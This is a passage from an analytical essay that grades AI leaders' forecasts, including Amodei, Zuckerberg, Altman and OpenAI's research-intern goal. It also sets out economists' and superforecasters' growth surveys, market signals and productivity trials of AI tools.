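A more charitable reading is that Amodei meant only Anthropic. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the prediction was "absolutely true" within Anthropic, but when pressed said it held "on many teams". *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, estimated that AI wrote about 50% of the code that engineers merged into the company's shared software. Redwood also estimated that Amodei's wording implied roughly a 65% chance of the prediction coming true within six months. That gives him a Brier score of 0.42, worse than the 0.25 he would have got by saying 50%.

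Redwood expected the 90% to arrive 9 to 15 months after the prediction instead of 3 to 6, which was about right. Ten months after the prediction, in January 2026, Boris Cherny, who runs Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, said that "pretty much 100%" of the company's code was AI-generated (Fortune (2026)). In May, however, Anthropic put the figure at more than 80%. The company explains that its leaders' estimates of 90% or more include scripts and experiments, whereas the lower figure covers only merged lines that it can trace to Claude. Some of the remaining lines come from other automatic tools, so people wrote less than a fifth by hand. At Anthropic, the prediction came true about four months late by the looser count, and was at least eight months late by the stricter one.

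Amodei was still much closer to the truth than someone who expected Anthropic's programmers to go on working as before would have been. Claude wrote only a low single-digit percentage of the company's merged code before Claude Code came out in February 2025.

The share of code is also a poor measure of how much human work AI has replaced. Suppose a programmer writes 100 lines a day, and AI adds 900 lines of small tools that nobody would otherwise have made. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the programmer does as much work as before. Daring Fireball's *Claim Chowder* (2026), a review of the prediction one year on, similarly suggests that AI may well write more than 90% of all new lines, but largely because people now use it to make programs that would not otherwise have existed. When The Information asked Claude in autumn 2025 how its maker's prediction had held up, the answer began with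 "Grade: F".

In January 2025, Mark Zuckerberg said that Meta and its rivals would "probably in 2025" have AI that could "effectively be a sort of mid-level engineer", and he made the same case to investors later that month (Fortune (2025)). In April he said that AI would write most of Meta's code within 12 to 18 months. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg 'predicts' AI will write most of Meta's code* (2025) accused him of moving the goalposts. A fairer description is that he made a different and easier prediction, about code instead of engineers.

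A year after the first prediction, Meta's finance chief, Susan Li, said that output per engineer had risen 30% since the start of 2025, mostly because of coding agents, and that the heaviest users' output had risen 80% in a year (Axios' *Zuck's vision for an AI-powered workforce* (2026)). That is a big gain, but it came from engineers with better tools. If AI could do the work of a mid-level engineer on its own, Meta could have raised output by more than 30% by renting more computers.

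Zuckerberg's prediction of a mid-level AI engineer probably came true in the first half of 2026, a few months late, judging by figures from Anthropic. Claude succeeded at 76% of the most open-ended programming tasks that Anthropic's staff gave it in May 2026, up from about 26% in November 2025, just before Zuckerberg's deadline. These figures call for some caution, because another copy of Claude judged the successes. But in one of these tasks, an engineer pointed Claude at an upgrade that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and in about two hours it did what Anthropic says would normally take two to three days. That would be a good result for a mid-level engineer.

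### Agents, discoveries and "smarter than any human"

In January 2025 Sam Altman wrote in his essay *Reflections* that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and "materially change the output of companies". Meta's 30% figure is direct evidence that this happened at one large company, though only in programming. In July 2026, Meta (2026) still described coding as the first field in which agents had "really taken off", and said that engineers were more willing than most people to spend time making them work. Altman's prediction was correct but modest, since he said "may" and a change at a few companies would have fulfilled it.

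Altman's June 2025 essay, *The Gentle Singularity*, made a bolder prediction, that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights". AI found new mathematical proofs in 2026, which is enough to count that prediction as a success. In October 2025 he was more cautious and said that OpenAI's systems might make "small new discoveries" in 2026 and perhaps big ones in 2028. That forecast was unusual in being too cautious, because the big discoveries came about two years early. Anyone who automatically pushed back his dates would have been less accurate than someone who took them at face value.

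Musk's record on AI itself is poorer. In March 2024 he wrote that "AI will probably be smarter than any single human next year". He did not define "smarter", but the prediction was wrong under any common meaning of the word. GPT-5, one of the best models of 2025, scored 57% on a test designed around the abilities of a well-educated adult. In January 2026 Musk moved the date to the end of 2026, or 2027 at the latest. AI has since beaten the best mathematicians to some famous proofs, but it still needs human help with much ordinary office and research work.

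### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI's clearest success is the research intern, a goal it announced on a livestream on 28 October 2025. Altman was cautious on the livestream, saying "we think it is plausible" that OpenAI would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 (Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026)). In a written summary on X, he called it an internal goal and said "we may totally fail". OpenAI planned to run the systems on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that do most of the computing for AI (MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* (2026)).

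Altman preferred this "intern-level" target to a date for AGI, a term he called "hugely overloaded" (TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* (2025)). It was an improvement, but still vague, because interns' abilities vary widely. Before the deadline, Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, narrowed it to a system that could take on tasks "that would take a person a few days" (The Decoder).

On 6 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it had met its goal of building an "automated research intern". Its definition now mentioned work lasting a few days, which made the claim easier to check than under the October 2025 wording. The new definition also limited the work to "well-defined research tasks under human direction", dropped the number of chips, and didn't specify how many of the longer tasks the system had to finish. This doesn't look like cheating, since a human intern also gets well-defined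 tasks and a supervisor, but OpenAI settled the definition in the month of the deadline, when it would already have known what its system could do. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the result.

OpenAI's usage figures show that its researchers rely on the system. Before June 2026, the company's agents ran for fewer hours than its researchers worked. By mid-August they were running for 3.1 workdays per human workday. The median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000 a day. Researchers were each running more experiments than at any time since OpenAI began counting in January 2025, though the company had also bought a lot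 more computing power in that time.

*OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) mistakenly presents OpenAI's figure of 3.1 workdays as three days of "research output" for every human day. OpenAI measured running time, not results. It also counted everyone in its research organisation as a researcher, including project managers.

The claim could still be true even though people intervened in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, because few interns work a whole day without asking a question. But OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks get more complex, so the longer tasks in the definition presumably need even more help. Needing that help would be a serious problem for a claim to have built an independent researcher. OpenAI also used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded, and left out those with uncertain outcomes.

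The most convincing evidence is a change in how the staff behave. Researchers post fewer requests for technical help on one of OpenAI's main internal channels, and one team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, said in July that he would choose the company's GPT-5.6 model over a human intern for most tasks (The Information). He works for the company, but he knows the job well. On balance OpenAI met its target, though an outsider might have defined it somewhat more strictly.

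### Sceptics who were wrong

TechRadar's article on the October livestream predicted that no AI research intern would be useful enough to help people do their jobs "until AI is 100% accurate". OpenAI's agents are far from 100% accurate, yet researchers use them all day. The article assumed that checking an answer takes as long as producing it. If an agent does a day's work for someone and checking it takes an hour, the agent is useful even when one answer in three is wrong.

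Other sceptics have made worse mistakes. Douglas Hofstadter guessed in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that any program able to beat everybody at chess would have general intelligence, but Deep Blue could only play chess. In January 2022 Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, said that a model trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves when somebody pushes the table. OpenAI's models were soon answering correctly when asked what would happen to the object. Hofstadter and LeCun both knew the field well, but each assumed that AI would need to acquire an ability the way people do.

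These examples are as selective as the famous failures of the optimists. A fairer comparison needs a forecaster who writes predictions down and grades all of them. The State of AI Report, a yearly review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, has done this since 2018. It makes six to ten predictions a year, each naming an event and a deadline about twelve months away. Of the 69 predictions that State of AI Report (2026) has graded, 33 were hits, 13 were partly right and 23 were misses. That is a success rate of 48%, or 57% if a partial hit counts as half.

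That is better than it may sound, because most of the predictions were about unlikely events. One of the hardest in State of AI Report's *The Calls We Got Right* was a 2024 prediction that a freely available model would beat OpenAI's o1 on reasoning tests. The Chinese company DeepSeek achieved this within three months. State of AI Report grades its own predictions, but it publishes a reason for every verdict and does not change the predictions' wording afterwards.

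Most of its misses were about timing. In 2018 it predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip firms would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war, which was a miss in 2019 but plainly true by 2022. It was more accurate on companies' products and the use of AI (75%, with half credit) and research results (63%) than on investment (38%). One of its investment misses was the sceptical prediction that money for humanoid robots would dry up if nobody found a market for them.

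### Why the dates slip

Vague terms explain some of the hits and misses. Amodei's "the code" could mean all the code in the world or the code that one company merges. In autumn 2025, AI's share was about 22% by the first meaning and about 50% by the second. A forecaster who chooses the meaning afterwards will usually choose the one that makes the forecast right.

A second cause is confusing what AI can do with what people use it for. Hinton did this with radiologists. Amodei's case is more surprising, since he was predicting the habits of his own staff a few months ahead. Presumably he knew how good his models were but, working among people who like trying new tools, misjudged how quickly engineers would change the way they worked.

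AI companies also have a commercial reason to predict early dates, which help to justify the money they raise and spend. Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, noted that OpenAI announced its research targets on the day it completed a restructuring that made it easier to raise money. OpenAI had about $1.4 trillion of computing commitments to pay for. Zuckerberg made his forecasts while Meta was asking investors to accept spending of up to $65 billion in 2025 and $135 billion in 2026. Nolan (2026) reported that Anthropic was worth almost $1 trillion and was preparing to sell shares to the public when it published its account of AI speeding up its own research.

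But money can't be the whole explanation. Simon and Newell had no shares to sell in 1958 and were wrong by a factor of four. Anthropic also has a particular reason not to exaggerate. Redwood points out that the company's plan for handling dangerous AI depends on people trusting what it tells them about its models, and an executive who won't admit to a small forecasting error about code makes that trust harder to earn. Amodei's failure to correct himself troubled Redwood more than the prediction did. Redwood also praised him for making a prediction that others could check, because without such praise companies may learn to say nothing specific.

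However, AI companies know things that outsiders do not. In August 2025 Altman said that OpenAI already had better models than GPT-5 but lacked the computing capacity to offer them (Fortune (2025)). Anthropic's staff also worked with its Mythos Preview model before its release. An insider who predicts what AI will be able to do in six months may therefore be partly describing a model they have already used or seen. This advantage should shrink quickly for longer-range forecasts, because insiders have not seen the models that will exist in 2030.

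Companies can also make their own predictions come true. Altman called the intern and the later AI researcher the "core thrust of our research program". A company working towards its own forecast is more likely to be right than an outsider who is guessing. Forecasts of growth or unemployment don't have this advantage, because the outcomes depend on millions of other people.

Amodei told Patel in early 2026 that AI had advanced about as he expected, "plus or minus a year or two here and there". An error of that size is as large as the forecast itself when he claims that powerful AI might be one to two years away, though it would be very accurate for a forecast twenty years ahead.

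### How much to discount a company's date

Of the six predictions in the table made since 2024, three came true by their deadlines, close to the State of AI Report's 48%. This suggests a rough rule that when a company confidently says AI will be able to do something by a given date, the chance that it will is about 50%. Four of the six came true within twice the promised time, as did Amodei's on the looser count of Anthropic's code. Musk's has not come true yet, but twice its promised time does not run out until September 2027.

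This is a small sample of six predictions from five forecasters, and the results are related because all six predictions fell in a period of very fast progress. If AI had stalled in 2025, most of them would have failed. Two of the three successes were also fairly easy to achieve, because Altman's prediction required little and OpenAI judged whether its own had come true.

Whether we judge forecasts by the recent record or the older one greatly changes what to expect by 2031. In October 2025, OpenAI announced an automated AI researcher for March 2028, 29 months later. Doubling that wait moves the date to August 2030, and multiplying it by four, as with computer chess, moves it to June 2035. Amodei's outer date for powerful AI moves from January 2028 to January 2030 if the wait doubles, and to January 2034 if it quadruples. In a similar forecast in March 2025, he was "maybe 70 or 80 percent"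 confident that within two to four years AI would be as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners across many fields and able to do any remote work. March 2029, the end of that range, will be a good test of his judgment.

The smaller discount seems more reasonable for programming and mathematics, where AI companies can test results immediately and have recently missed their predicted dates by months. The larger one fits the record better for abilities that involve the physical world, such as driving. Neither helps much with predictions about jobs. Hospitals are still training radiologists ten years after Hinton's warning, and multiplying his five-year forecast by any number would not have helped a medical student in 2016 decide whether to become one.

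## What surveys, forecasting tournaments and markets expect

AI company leaders benefit from predicting large effects soon, so their forecasts are worth comparing with those of people who have less at stake. Economists, superforecasters and the public mostly expect AI to improve quickly while the economy grows at close to its present pace. Few expect growth anywhere near Amodei's 10–20% a year.

The most detailed evidence comes from Karger and colleagues, who surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts from companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public between October 2025 and February 2026. The questions took eight hours on average to answer, and the experts earned $100 an hour, so the answers probably reflect more thought than those in an ordinary poll.

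### Three versions of 2030

The respondents read three descriptions of what AI might be able to do at the end of 2030. They then gave the probability that a panel of experts would choose each one as the best match.

In the slow scenario, AI writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student but rarely finds new solutions to hard problems. It can do about half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day, and robots can unload the dishwasher in some homes. In the moderate scenario, AI does almost all freelance programming jobs that take a person up to five days, drafts novels that a publisher would accept with normal editing, and drives anywhere a person can. In the rapid scenario, no freelance programmer can outperform AI. It shortens years of research to months or days and writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, and robots can fix the plumbing in any home in the world.

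The table gives average probabilities and median growth rates. The growth rates cover the five years from the start of 2025 to the start of 2030.

| | Economists | AI experts | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of slow progress | 38.6% | 38.1% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
| Chance of moderate progress | 47.4% | 45.9% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Chance of rapid progress | 14.0% | 16.1% | 12.6% | 18.1% |
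| GDP growth per year | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.4% |
| GDP growth per year if progress is rapid | 3.3% | 3.7% | 3.7% | 3.5% |
| TFP growth per year | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| TFP growth per year if progress is rapid | 2.0% | 1.9% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

The often-quoted 3.5% growth figure is the economists' forecast for 2045–49 in the rapid scenario. For the years to 2030, they expected growth of 3.3% if progress is rapid, 2.6% if it is moderate and 2.0% if it is slow. Weighted by the probability of each scenario, these figures average 2.5%, which matches the economists' overall forecast.

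A forecast of 2.5% is slightly more optimistic than most institutional forecasts. Of nine forecasts from governments, banks and other institutions for the same years, eight were between 1.9% and 2.1%. The economists expected TFP, which had recently grown by about 1% a year, to grow 0.2 points faster. The computer boom of the late 1990s added about 0.65 points to TFP growth. If AI progress is rapid, TFP growth would rise by about one point, and labour productivity would grow by 3.2% a year instead of 2.0%.

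Even assuming rapid AI progress, the typical economist gave only a 10% chance that growth would exceed 5.5% a year, and the typical AI expert gave a 10% chance that it would exceed 6.5%. Under the same assumption, the economists expected unemployment of 6%, far below the 10–20% that Amodei warned of.

The economists expected so little mainly because they thought AI would spread slowly. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to affect productivity, and they also cited ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They expected generative AI to assist with 10.1% of American working hours at the start of 2030, up from roughly 3.4% in late 2024. If AI made those additional hours a quarter more productive, output per hour would rise by less than 2% over the whole period, about a third of a percentage point a year. Their growth forecast is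 therefore reasonable if their forecast of AI use is right, and the forecast of AI use will be much easier to check.

The growth forecasts also stop at the beginning of 2030, while the scenarios describe the end of that year, so some of the abilities in the rapid scenario could arrive too late to affect the forecast growth. They include 2025 as well, which was nearly over when many people answered. If the economy grew by 2.4% in both 2025 and 2026, it would have to grow by 3.9% a year from 2027 to 2029 to reach the rapid forecast's average of 3.3%. The rapid forecast therefore implies faster growth in the later years than its average suggests, but it doesn't cover 2030 or 2031, when the effects of rapid progress should be largest.

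### Who answered

Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and kept the answers of 121, or 2.5%. With so few replies, a selection effect is likely. The economists who took part were younger, more often European and less cited than those who did not. Correcting for experience and continent changed the results little, but the researchers could not correct for opinions about AI. An economist willing to spend eight hours on a survey about AI probably finds the subject more important than the average economist does.

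The survey form may also have influenced the answers. It showed a chart of past growth, which the researchers acknowledge could have kept forecasts close to the historical average. It also showed results from an earlier panel, whose members had on average expected 47.9% of experts to choose the moderate scenario. The economists' own average for that scenario was 47.4%.

That earlier panel was the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute surveys every month. The institute had asked panelists what share of experts would choose each scenario, not how likely each scenario was. Someone who is sure that 23% of experts will choose "rapid" and 77% "moderate" gives "rapid" no chance of being the most common choice. The institute has revised how it reported these answers, according to the discussion of its *Introducing LEAP*.

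Karger and colleagues classed only two of the 69 economists as well known. For *AI and Growth*, the Kent Clark Center asked its American and European panels of more prominent economists in 2025 whether AI would substantially increase the growth of income per person over the next ten years. Weighted by confidence, 46% of the Americans agreed, 8% disagreed and 47% were uncertain. The Europeans' answers were almost the same.

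"Substantially" could mean anything from half a point to ten points, so the poll is consistent with the small numbers in the longer survey. Olivier Blanchard, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, was one of the few to give a figure. He put the chance that AI would add at least half a point to productivity growth at more than 50%.

### The scenarios compared with AI in December 2026

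AI has already exceeded parts of the slow scenario, four years before its date. In that scenario, AI rarely solves difficult problems in new ways, but AI has since proved the Riemann hypothesis. The scenario also has AI doing half of all one-day freelance programming jobs, and Anthropic's figures for Claude suggest that AI had passed that level by May 2026.

The moderate scenario is still some way off, even in programming. It requires AI to do five-day jobs as reliably as a professional, but in mid-2026 OpenAI's agents still often needed human help with much shorter ones. Progress has been slower in the physical world, where no car can yet drive itself everywhere a person can.

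Respondents to a survey today would probably give the slow scenario less weight. As in the original survey, they would have to choose one label for AI that is far ahead in mathematics and behind in housework. The original had no option below "slow", so anyone who expected even less progress had to choose that.

### Do people disagree about AI or about the economy?

The economist Tom Cunningham thinks that growth forecasts differ mainly because forecasters expect different things of AI, rather than because they disagree about economics. His paper *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists 14 published estimates of how much AI will add to yearly growth, ranging from 0.07 to 30 percentage points. The lowest is based on AI affecting 4.6% of tasks within ten years, while one of the highest is based on AI being able to do all work within twenty.

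Karger and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion by measuring what the spread in their respondents' forecasts consists of. They first turned each economist's forecasts into a probability distribution, and then divided the variance of all the distributions together, a measure of how widely they spread, into four parts. These are the results for GDP growth up to 2030:

| Source of the spread | Share |
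|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth, at a given pace of AI progress | 78.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth, at a given pace of AI progress | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about the pace of AI progress | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about the pace of AI progress | 0.3% |

Most of the spread in the economists' forecasts comes from each economist's great uncertainty, not from disagreement among them. Differing views about the economy account for over fifty times as much of the disagreement as differing views about AI.

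The spread of the economists' answers explains the size of that gap. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a probability of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. But they expected rapid progress to add only about one percentage point to growth, so a difference of 13 percentage points in probability changes the overall forecast by about 0.13 points. The middle half of their growth forecasts for the rapid scenario ran from 2.9% to 4.5%, a difference of 1.6 points.

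The method exaggerates the result a little. The researchers had to merge the slow and moderate scenarios, so disagreement about which of those two will happen counts as disagreement about the economy. Judging by the spread of the economists' answers, correcting this would move only one or two percentage points of the 16.1%. A more serious problem is that the "rapid" scenario has no upper limit, so two economists who forecast 3% and 10% growth in it may be imagining very different AI systems. The researchers think this effect was small, because most respondents explained their answers in similar terms.

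The people Cunningham studied also differed from those Karger's team surveyed. Very few people in the survey expected AI to do all human work soon, while Cunningham's list includes models that assume it will. Economists probably disagree with one another mostly about economics, as the survey found, but that doesn't explain why AI companies expect so much more from AI than economists do.

### Anthropic's staff and the public

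*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey from Anthropic, addresses that second gap more directly by putting mostly the same questions to US adults and Anthropic's staff. Of the staff who responded, 91% expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of the public. More than half of the staff who responded thought AI would be able to do at least 80% of their current work by then, while 5% of American workers expected this of their own work.

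The August 2026 survey covered 10,980 adults and 1,334 staff, according to *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study. When the researchers entered each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, the median growth rate for 2030 was 5.4% for the public and 17.1% for the staff. Beliefs about how much time AI saves contributed most to the difference.

These growth rates come from the model, not from the respondents' own forecasts. Members of the public who forecast growth directly for Karger and colleagues gave a median of 2.4%, less than half of what the model calculates from similar people's views about their own work. Either people don't work out what their beliefs about AI imply for the economy, or the model leaves out obstacles that they have in mind. The model also applies the same economic assumptions to everybody, so the gap between 5.4% and 17.1% doesn't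 reflect any disagreement about economics and cannot settle the dispute with Cunningham.

Better evidence for Cunningham's side is that in both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong.

Anthropic's staff may know more than the public because they use the newest models all day. Among people who use AI at work, 59% of the staff and 26% of the public said that AI cuts the time for a task it suits to a quarter or less. But the staff work for a company that will be worth more if they are right. Many of them also write software, the work in which AI has advanced most, so their experience may not apply to nurses or shop managers.

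### Forecasts that keep moving

In February 2026, LEAP's economists gave the rapid scenario a median probability of 20%, while those in the longer survey, most of whom had probably answered earlier, gave it 10%. The two groups were different people, so the increase may not be entirely due to people changing their minds. Both groups had a median growth forecast of 2.5%. The computer scientists on the panel expected 5% growth if progress was rapid.

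By spring, the panel had also raised its view of AI's long-run importance. Most experts thought AI's impact by 2040 would most likely resemble that of electricity, up from 38% of the same experts in summer 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The panel's dates for AGI are still much later than the companies'. LEAP counts AI as AGI if it beats a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful tasks, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system existed. Assuming it happens at all, the median date was 2050 for experts and 2047 for superforecasters.

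The experts gave AGI an 80% chance of arriving this century. Assuming it does, they gave a 25% chance that it arrives by 2039 and a 50% chance by 2050. Their overall chances are therefore about 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050, reaching 50% in about 2057. Hassabis gave AGI a 50% chance by the end of 2030, though he may have been using a less demanding definition.

Individual forecasters change their predicted dates for AGI in response to news. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023-2026* (2026) tracks a number of these forecasters. Only one moved his date closer during 2025, but everyone who changed a date between January and April 2026 moved it closer. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because they are probably all reacting to the same few models.

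### The record of past surveys

Past surveys about what AI will be able to do can be checked against what happened. In 2016 the researcher Katja Grace asked 352 AI researchers when AI would reach 32 milestones, such as writing a school essay or folding laundry. Alexander graded their answers in 2023 in *Through a Glass Darkly* and found no bias toward predicting milestones too early or too late. Six arrived earlier than the researchers expected and six arrived later.

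Grace repeated the survey in summer 2022, and this time the researchers did badly. Alexander counted nine milestones that AI had reached by 2023, all of them earlier than the median forecast. The researchers had given eight of them less than a 10% chance of arriving that soon. ChatGPT reached five of the nine about three months after the survey, though the researchers had forecast four to ten years. AI had reached some of the others before the survey began. For example, it won at poker in 2019, but the researchers expected that in 2027.

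Alexander suspects that people choose a waiting time that sounds sensible, whatever the year. If someone always says "six years" for a moderately hard task, how accurate they look depends on when it happens to be achieved. The data partly support this, because the typical predicted date moved three years later over the six years between the surveys. It would have moved six years later if the researchers had simply repeated the same wait.

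The biggest error was in mathematics. In 2016 the researchers expected AI to prove theorems worthy of the top journals in 2066, and in 2022 they expected it in 2037, but it happened by 2026. They were too optimistic about physical skills. They had expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none could in 2023.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the evidence does. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median date was 2061 for machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people, but 2138 when the question was about every occupation. The median for the question about tasks was still 2060 in the 2022 survey, then moved to 2047 a year later, after ChatGPT's release, in a survey of 2,778 researchers.

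### Professional forecasters did no better on mathematics

Skilled forecasters also underestimated AI's progress in mathematics. In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI's scores on several tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from school competitions, on which the best model then scored about 7%. The forecasters expected 12.7% by June 2022, and the actual score was 50.3%. They underestimated progress on a broad test of knowledge too (forecast 57.1%, actual 67.5%), but overestimated it on recognising deliberately distorted images (forecast 70.4%, actual 66.6%).

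The Forecasting Research Institute ran a larger contest in 2022, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which superforecasters and specialists debated their forecasts. They were asked when AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students. The superforecasters' median was 2035 and the specialists' was 2030. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance of this happening by then, and the specialists 8.6%. Their Brier scores were 0.95 and 0.84, both close to the worst possible score of 1.

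The panel again underestimated the pace of progress in 2026. In April, LEAP's experts forecast the longest software task AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. This is a stricter version of the usual time horizon, which requires 50% success. The record was then 1.5 hours, and the median forecast was 3.4 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that on 8 May, before the survey had closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. This result came less than three weeks into the eight-month forecast period and covered most of the increase the experts had expected.

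These misses are related, since they mostly concern mathematics and programming, where AI has improved fastest. Forecasts on a wider range of AI questions have done better. Alexander reports that Metaculus, a website that scores forecasts from thousands of people, clearly beat a simple statistical rule on 56 yes-or-no questions about AI, though by about 30% less than on its questions in general.

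Forecasters have tended to expect AI's mental abilities to improve more slowly than they did, while company leaders have tended to expect progress too soon. Correcting for the forecasters' error would raise the economists' growth forecasts only slightly. If the economists had given the rapid scenario a 50% chance instead of 14%, their own figures would imply growth of about 2.8% a year instead of 2.5%. If growth reaches 10%, the economists' main mistake will have been about how the economy responds to AI, and neither they nor the AI companies have a track record on that question yet.

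### What interest rates and share prices can reveal

Investors also make forecasts, and they lose money when they are wrong. Interest rates should contain information about growth because people who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save today. Lenders can then demand more. A standard formula in economics describes this:

real interest rate = impatience + (dislike of uneven spending × expected growth)

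The real interest rate is the interest rate after inflation, and growth means growth in spending per person. If impatience is 1% and the dislike of uneven spending is 1, expected growth of 2% gives a real interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 10% gives 11%.

Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish applied this reasoning to AI in *Transformative AI, Existential Risk, and Real Interest Rates*, which first appeared in 2023. They found evidence from several countries that higher long-term real rates tend to come before faster growth. They argued that fear of human extinction should also raise rates, because people have less reason to save for a future they don't expect to see. Long-term real rates in the United States were below 2% at the time, so they concluded that investors did not expect AI to bring either explosive growth or extinction in the next few decades.

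Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi ran a more direct test in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025). They looked at how US bond yields, the interest rates that investors earn on bonds, changed around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. On average, long-term yields fell and stayed lower for weeks. According to the formula, investors lowered their growth forecasts or became less worried about extreme outcomes.

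However, yields could also fall if new models made office workers fear for their jobs and save more, even while everyone expected faster growth. The formula leaves this out because it treats the country as one person who receives all the gains. There were also only a few major releases, and other news moves bond prices in the same weeks.

Interest rates are a particularly poor guide to small probabilities. Suppose growth is 2% for five years and then jumps to 10% for the next five. With the numbers above, a ten-year bond should yield about 7%. If investors think this has a 10% chance, and otherwise expect 2% growth throughout, the yield should be about 3.4% instead of 3%. Government borrowing or a change in central bank policy can easily move yields by that much. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors are not confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they rule it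 out.

High interest rates would be ambiguous too. The largest technology companies plan to spend about $5 trillion on AI infrastructure by 2030, according to the Kent Clark Center. Borrowing on that scale could raise rates whether or not the data centres pay for themselves.

When the Clark Center polled its economists in 2025, the S&P 500 index of large American companies had risen by about 15% that year, largely on hopes for AI. But high share prices need not mean that investors expect fast growth. In the simplest model, a share's price is its yearly dividend divided by the gap between the return investors require and the growth of dividends. With a required return of 6% and growth of 2%, shares cost 25 times their dividends. If expected growth rises to 10%, interest rates also rise by eight points, so the required return becomes 14% and shares still cost 25 times their dividends.

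Comparing companies avoids some of this problem. In *Generative AI and Firm Values* (2023), Andrea Eisfeldt, Gregor Schubert and Miao Ben Zhang estimated how much of each American company's work generative AI could do. After ChatGPT's release, shares in the most exposed companies outperformed those in the least exposed by about 0.4% a day. Investors evidently expected AI to raise those companies' profits, but a company can increase its profits by paying less in wages or taking customers from a rival, without the economy growing faster than its usual 2% a year.

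## Experiments on how much time and effort AI saves

The economists' growth forecast in Karger's survey is reasonable if AI lets people get about a quarter more done in the hours they use it. Experiments can test that figure.

The most reliable experiments are randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets AI. If a company compares workers who chose to use AI with those who didn't, the AI users may do better only because good workers were more likely to choose it. Random assignment should spread good workers about evenly between the groups if they are large, so a big difference in results is probably due to AI.

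A trial is much weaker evidence about a whole firm, because the researchers measure only the time until the worker finishes the task. If a clerk finishes a report an hour early and it then waits a day for a manager's signature, the firm gains very little. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a similar bottleneck in software companies, where code review held back part of the gain from AI agents. Workers can also keep the saved time for themselves. Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed Korean workers and estimated that AI cut working time by 3.8%, or about an hour and a half in a 40-hour week. Workers who saved more time hardly produced more, because they mostly spent it on leisure at work. A trial also can't show what happens to prices and wages once every firm has the same tool.

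### Who gains most

Two trials from 2023 strongly influenced economists. In one, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave 453 professionals short writing tasks from their own occupations and let half use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT took 40% less time, and graders rated their work 18% higher. The weaker writers gained most. In his low forecast for the economy, Acemoglu assumes an average gain of 27% per task, based on this trial and the call-centre study.

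Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 management consultants. On tasks that suited GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, consultants who used it worked about 25% faster and produced better answers. The researchers also chose a business problem that they knew was beyond GPT-4. Consultants with AI were about a fifth less likely to solve it correctly, a result that *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) also cites. Many accepted the AI's convincing but wrong answer. Today's models are far better and might well solve that problem, but users still have to notice when a task is too hard for the AI.

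More recent trials outside software have found gains of a similar size. *Does AI Save Time on Product Design?* (Stewart, Anise and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial with 50 product designers and 50 product managers, who decide what a product should do but don't usually draw it. Everyone had to make three changes to the design of a social media app: convert it to dark mode, add an item to a menu, and make a comment box slide out when somebody clicks an icon. Half could use Figma Make, a tool that changes a design by following written instructions. Among those who finished, people with the tool took about 20% less time, averaged across the three tasks.

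The managers gained far more than the designers. AI saved them about 22 minutes over the three tasks, which made them almost as fast as designers working without AI. It also raised their chance of finishing the comment box from roughly 37% to 75%. The managers who finished it without AI were probably the most skilled, so comparing finishing times may understate what AI saves an ordinary manager. For designers, the estimated total saving was seven and a half minutes in one statistical model and three in another, and the smaller figure could easily be due to chance. AI made them clearly faster only on the comment box, the hardest task.

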